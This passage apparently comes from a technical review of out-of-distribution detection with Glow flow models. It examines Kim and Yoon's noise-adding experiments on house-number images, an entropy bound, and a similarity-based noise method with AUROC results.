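The detector doesn't lose accuracy on the easy pair in the last row, unlike the compressed-length correction, which scored 0.771 there in the same study. But the detector is still weak at telling faces from CIFAR-10 photographs. The comparison is also somewhat biased in its favour, because its AUROC is calculated using the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, and nobody could choose that pair without examples of the unfamiliar data.

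### Adding noise to the house numbers

If the house numbers get high likelihood because their entropy is low, raising their entropy should make them easier to detect by likelihood. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to the house numbers but not to the CIFAR-10 photographs. The AUROC of plain likelihood rose from near zero without noise to close to 1 when the noise's standard deviation was above about 0.01, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Noise of that size shifts a colour value by only two or three levels out of 256. Glow trained on celebrity faces gave a similar curve.

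They derive a lower bound on how far the average NLL of the noisy house numbers exceeds that of the familiar images. In nats, with noise of standard deviation σ and d colour values per image, it is

(d/2) · ln(e^(2H(r)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(p) − KL(p‖q)

The first term is the lowest entropy the noisy images can have, so the bound rises with the noise. The bound leaves out the KL divergence from the noisy images to the model, which can only widen the gap.

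The noise looks faint but has a lot of entropy. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an entropy of 3.40 bits per colour value on the integer scale, and an image with this noise added has at least that much. No model could therefore have an expected score below 3.40 bits per dimension on the noisy house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow scored 3.464 on CIFAR-10. The entropy of the noise alone reaches that level at a standard deviation of 0.0104, almost exactly where detection became near-perfect.

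The experiment therefore confirms that entropy can determine the ranking, but it explains little about why clean house numbers score so well. Above that noise level, the noisy images would score worse than clean photographs regardless of why the clean house numbers had scored well. Adding the same noise to half of the CIFAR-10 test photographs would make that half look unfamiliar too.

Kim and Yoon also found a difference between models that entropy alone does not explain. They tested several Glow models with pure Gaussian noise as the unfamiliar data. The model trained on faces began to detect the noise at about the same low noise level as the model trained on house numbers, and at a much lower level than the CIFAR-10 model, although Kim and Yoon consider faces about as complex as CIFAR-10 photographs. They attribute the difference to the KL term.

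### Where the detection signal comes from

In practice, we don't know in advance which images are unfamiliar, so we can't add noise to those alone. Kim and Yoon solve this with a second network, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. It turns each image into a list of features, and the method finds the training image with the most similar features. The method then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 · (1 − λ), where λ is the similarity and is at most 1, so the images least like the training set get the most noise. Finally, it computes the flow's likelihood of the noisy image.

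They also tried giving the flow only the noise, with 0.1 in place of 0.4. The last column of this table uses the similarity itself as the score, without a flow.

| Training images → unfamiliar images | Plain likelihood | Picture plus noise | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
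| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

Kim and Yoon find it striking that the flow can rank pictures it never receives, and conclude that entropy rather than meaning governs its likelihoods. The noise-only version does show that a flow's likelihood falls as noise gets stronger. But λ sets the strength of the noise, so the likelihood is just a slightly noisy measure of λ. The information about which pictures are unfamiliar comes from the classifier's features, and the flow adds nothing to it on these four pairs. Kim and Yoon do not claim that their method beats similarity alone.

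To test whether the flow adds information, they replaced the real similarities with random numbers that were only slightly higher for familiar images. These numbers alone gave an AUROC of about 0.76. When they used the numbers to set the noise and then took the flow's likelihood, the AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.82, so the flow added information. However, all three tests used a flow trained on house numbers, and its plain likelihood had already detected the same unfamiliar images with an AUROC of at least 0.995.
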